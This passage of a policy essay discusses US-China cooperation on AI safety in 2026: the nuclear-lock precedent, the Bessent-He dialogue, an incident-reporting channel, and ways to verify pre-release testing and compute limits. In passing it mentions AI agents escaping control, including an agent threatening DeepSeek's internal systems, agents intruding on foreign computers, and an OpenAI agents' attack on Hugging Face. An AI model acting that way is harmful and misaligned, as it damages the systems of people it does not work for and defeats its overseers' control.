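In a November article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Abiri says the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. A hosting rule would give Washington something to offer in that discussion. But if the rule applied only to Chinese models, Beijing could reasonably call it another trade barrier.

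### The precedent of nuclear locks

The United States has helped a rival control a dangerous technology before. A permissive action link is a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for American weapons in Europe, partly to prevent their use without his authority. Bucknall and colleagues report that the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. They say this was possible because both sides gained from preventing an accidental escalation, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

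Sharing such a lock can have a military downside, because a country that trusts its locks can safely keep more weapons ready to fire. The recipient may also distrust the technology. After 2001, American officials debated giving it to Pakistan. The New York Times reported in 2007 that they decided the law prevented this, and that Pakistan suspected American parts would contain a secret switch for disabling its weapons. Chinese developers could have the same suspicion about American safety software, which is a good reason to share code that anyone can inspect.

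The comparison with nuclear locks fits the danger of losing control of AI fairly well, because in both cases the safeguard benefits its owner. Soviet leaders did not want a colonel to fire a missile without permission, and DeepSeek did not want its agent to bring down the company's internal systems.

The comparison with nuclear locks fits AI misuse badly. A government kept control of its nuclear weapons and their locks, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. The people at risk from misuse are also often in other countries, so a developer gains less from good safeguards than a nuclear power did from good locks.

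AI safeguards are also harder to separate from the technology they control. Better alignment often makes a model more useful, whereas a coded lock did not make a weapon more powerful. Lock designers could explain the basic idea once, but AI safeguards have to change as models improve, so sharing them requires lasting contact between the two sides. Much of the knowledge about AI safeguards also belongs to competing private companies.

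### The US-China dialogue

In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to begin an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, which is the official channel for this kind of cooperation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

Earlier U.S.-China talks on AI, held in Geneva in 2024, went badly. The Carnegie Endowment says that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

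In 2026 the officials responsible for trade took over. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first exchange in New York in September, during the eighth round of trade talks, according to China's Commerce Ministry, as reported by the financial news site Wallstreetcn. Days later the two governments published terms, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), under which they would exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, meet again in November, and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text uses "AI".

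On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had earlier named uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons as possible topics (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Testing practices are mostly protocols, which Bucknall and colleagues consider one of the easier things for rivals to share.

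The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new limits on renting chips took effect. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks mentions the agreement. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Trump also said that he and Xi would create "some joint safety mechanisms" but gave no details, according to TVN24's Polish report *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*.

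The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. By 5 December neither government seemed to have confirmed that the meeting took place or announced any result. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

One advantage of putting trade officials in charge is that He and Bessent meet often and have the authority to make deals. But they also negotiate tariffs and other trade disputes, which makes it easier to exchange safety promises for commercial concessions. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told AFP that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might help, as TAG24 reported.

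Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) says that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda, which leaves the United States to shape many of the proposed topics (Tsinghua CISS). Unofficial talks may help clarify China's aims. In November 2025, more than 30 Chinese and American participants met in Dubai to discuss how to rank AI risks and what each side means by "loss of control" (*The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025)).

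### Reporting incidents

The incident channel is the dialogue's most concrete result so far. It would matter most if an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other. Without an explanation, the victim could mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack. Tsinghua CISS raises this danger about AI-enabled cyber incidents in general. A useful alert would identify the agent, list the systems it had reached, and state whether its developer had stopped it.

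As of 17 November, the two governments had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Bucknall and colleagues say that any reporting system needs a shared definition of an incident, a minimum incident size for reporting, and rules on who receives which information.

Governments also need to learn of an incident before they can share information about it. Fist and colleagues describe the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026 that would require American developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models in internal use. Chinese rules already require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities.

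Incident reports pass on little capability if they leave out the details of an attack. A country can report that its agent stole a password through a software flaw without explaining how to exploit the flaw. Developers would learn about failures they should test for. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face is an obvious first case. The Center for American Progress recommends that American officials begin the talks with a technical briefing on it and take questions from the Chinese side.

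### Limits that bind both countries

None of this help removes catch-up pressure, because testing still takes time that a rival can use. Suppose a Chinese company is seven months behind and spends two months testing its next model. The gap grows to nine months if its American rival keeps going, but stays at seven if the rival also stops for two months. The limits would have to cover all the leading Chinese developers as well, since they also fear falling behind one another.

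Each side needs proof that the other is complying. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that expects its rival to race whatever happens does better by racing too. The Center for American Progress reports that Bessent made the same argument about a pause when he said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Chinese officials could say the same about American companies.

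The kind of limit matters as much as the proof. An equal ceiling on compute would restrict the United States much more, because it has many times as many chips. A proportional cut would preserve the American advantage, so Beijing would probably see it as another export control. An equal waiting period or an equal duty to test would avoid this problem, because it would delay both sides equally without specifying who should be ahead.

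A duty to test before release may be the easiest to verify, at least for open-weight models. After testing, the tester can publish a hash, a short code calculated from the model's weights that would change if anyone altered them. Once the model is released, anyone can calculate the code for the public weights and check whether it matches. This proves which model the tester examined and when, but not that the tests were thorough. Outsiders can't run the same check on closed American models, so their developers would have to give inspectors access.

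Verifying a ban on using a new model for research would be much harder, because the work happens inside the company. So would verifying a compute limit. Bucknall and colleagues describe several gaps:

- Methods for recording how chips are used are at an early stage, and they need protection against physical tampering or a backup such as spot checks of chip shipments.
- Inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security systems and other equipment.
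- A country that helps to design the checking tools could hide a way to fake compliance. Publishing the code and paying people to find flaws would reduce this risk.
- Mathematical proofs that software behaves as specified don't yet work for language models or complex agents.

A declaration of chips would also be hard to trust while Chinese companies use smuggled ones, which neither the companies nor Beijing has any reason to list. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. A treaty limiting capability would therefore lead to constant disputes. Limits on observable acts, such as releasing a model without testing it, look more practical.

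Verification tools would be useful whatever the talks achieve, because companies could also use them to prove claims to customers and regulators. Fist and colleagues recommend developing them now so that countries that distrust each other could make agreements later. They also think a longer American lead would give the United States more leverage in negotiations. That may be right, but the measures that lengthen the lead could make Beijing less willing to accept inspections.

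### Theft, bad faith and politics

Some American officials would object to any help because Chinese companies have distilled American models without permission and could use cooperation to do so again. This is a good argument against sharing automated hacking tasks or giving unlimited access to Claude. It is a much weaker argument against publishing test procedures, sending incident alerts or requiring tests before hosting, because none of these would help a developer much in building a stronger model.

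Others doubt that China would keep its side of a bargain. Chinese companies have a poor record on the Seoul commitments, and Schaefer expects Beijing to close itself off after a serious incident. The best protection is to choose measures that are worthwhile even if China does nothing in return. Publishing alignment research may meet that test, and a hosting rule certainly would, because the tester has results before any American cloud offers the model. An incident channel is riskier, since silence after an accident could be mistaken for proof that nothing happened.

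Talks can also be worth having when the two governments don't trust each other. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who say that discussions on AI safety give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Beijing presumably learns something about America's too, so American officials should decide beforehand what they are willing to reveal.

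China also worries about bad faith. In September, according to the Center for American Progress, the state broadcaster CCTV set out two conditions for talks: the United States should separate real security threats from commercial competition, and show that any rules bind its own companies equally. Washington could easily meet the second by applying the same tests to every open-weight model.

Political opposition may be the hardest obstacle. Members of Congress who are about to vote on tougher chip controls won't want to explain why the government is paying for Chinese researchers' compute. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reports. Xi would find it awkward to accept American inspectors while American chip controls remain in place.

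A hosting rule is easier to defend in Washington because it protects American customers and costs the government little. Opposition would come from American technology companies, whose objections have already helped stop the administration from restricting Chinese open-weight models. Tests that delay an untested model by 60 days would burden them much less than a ban.
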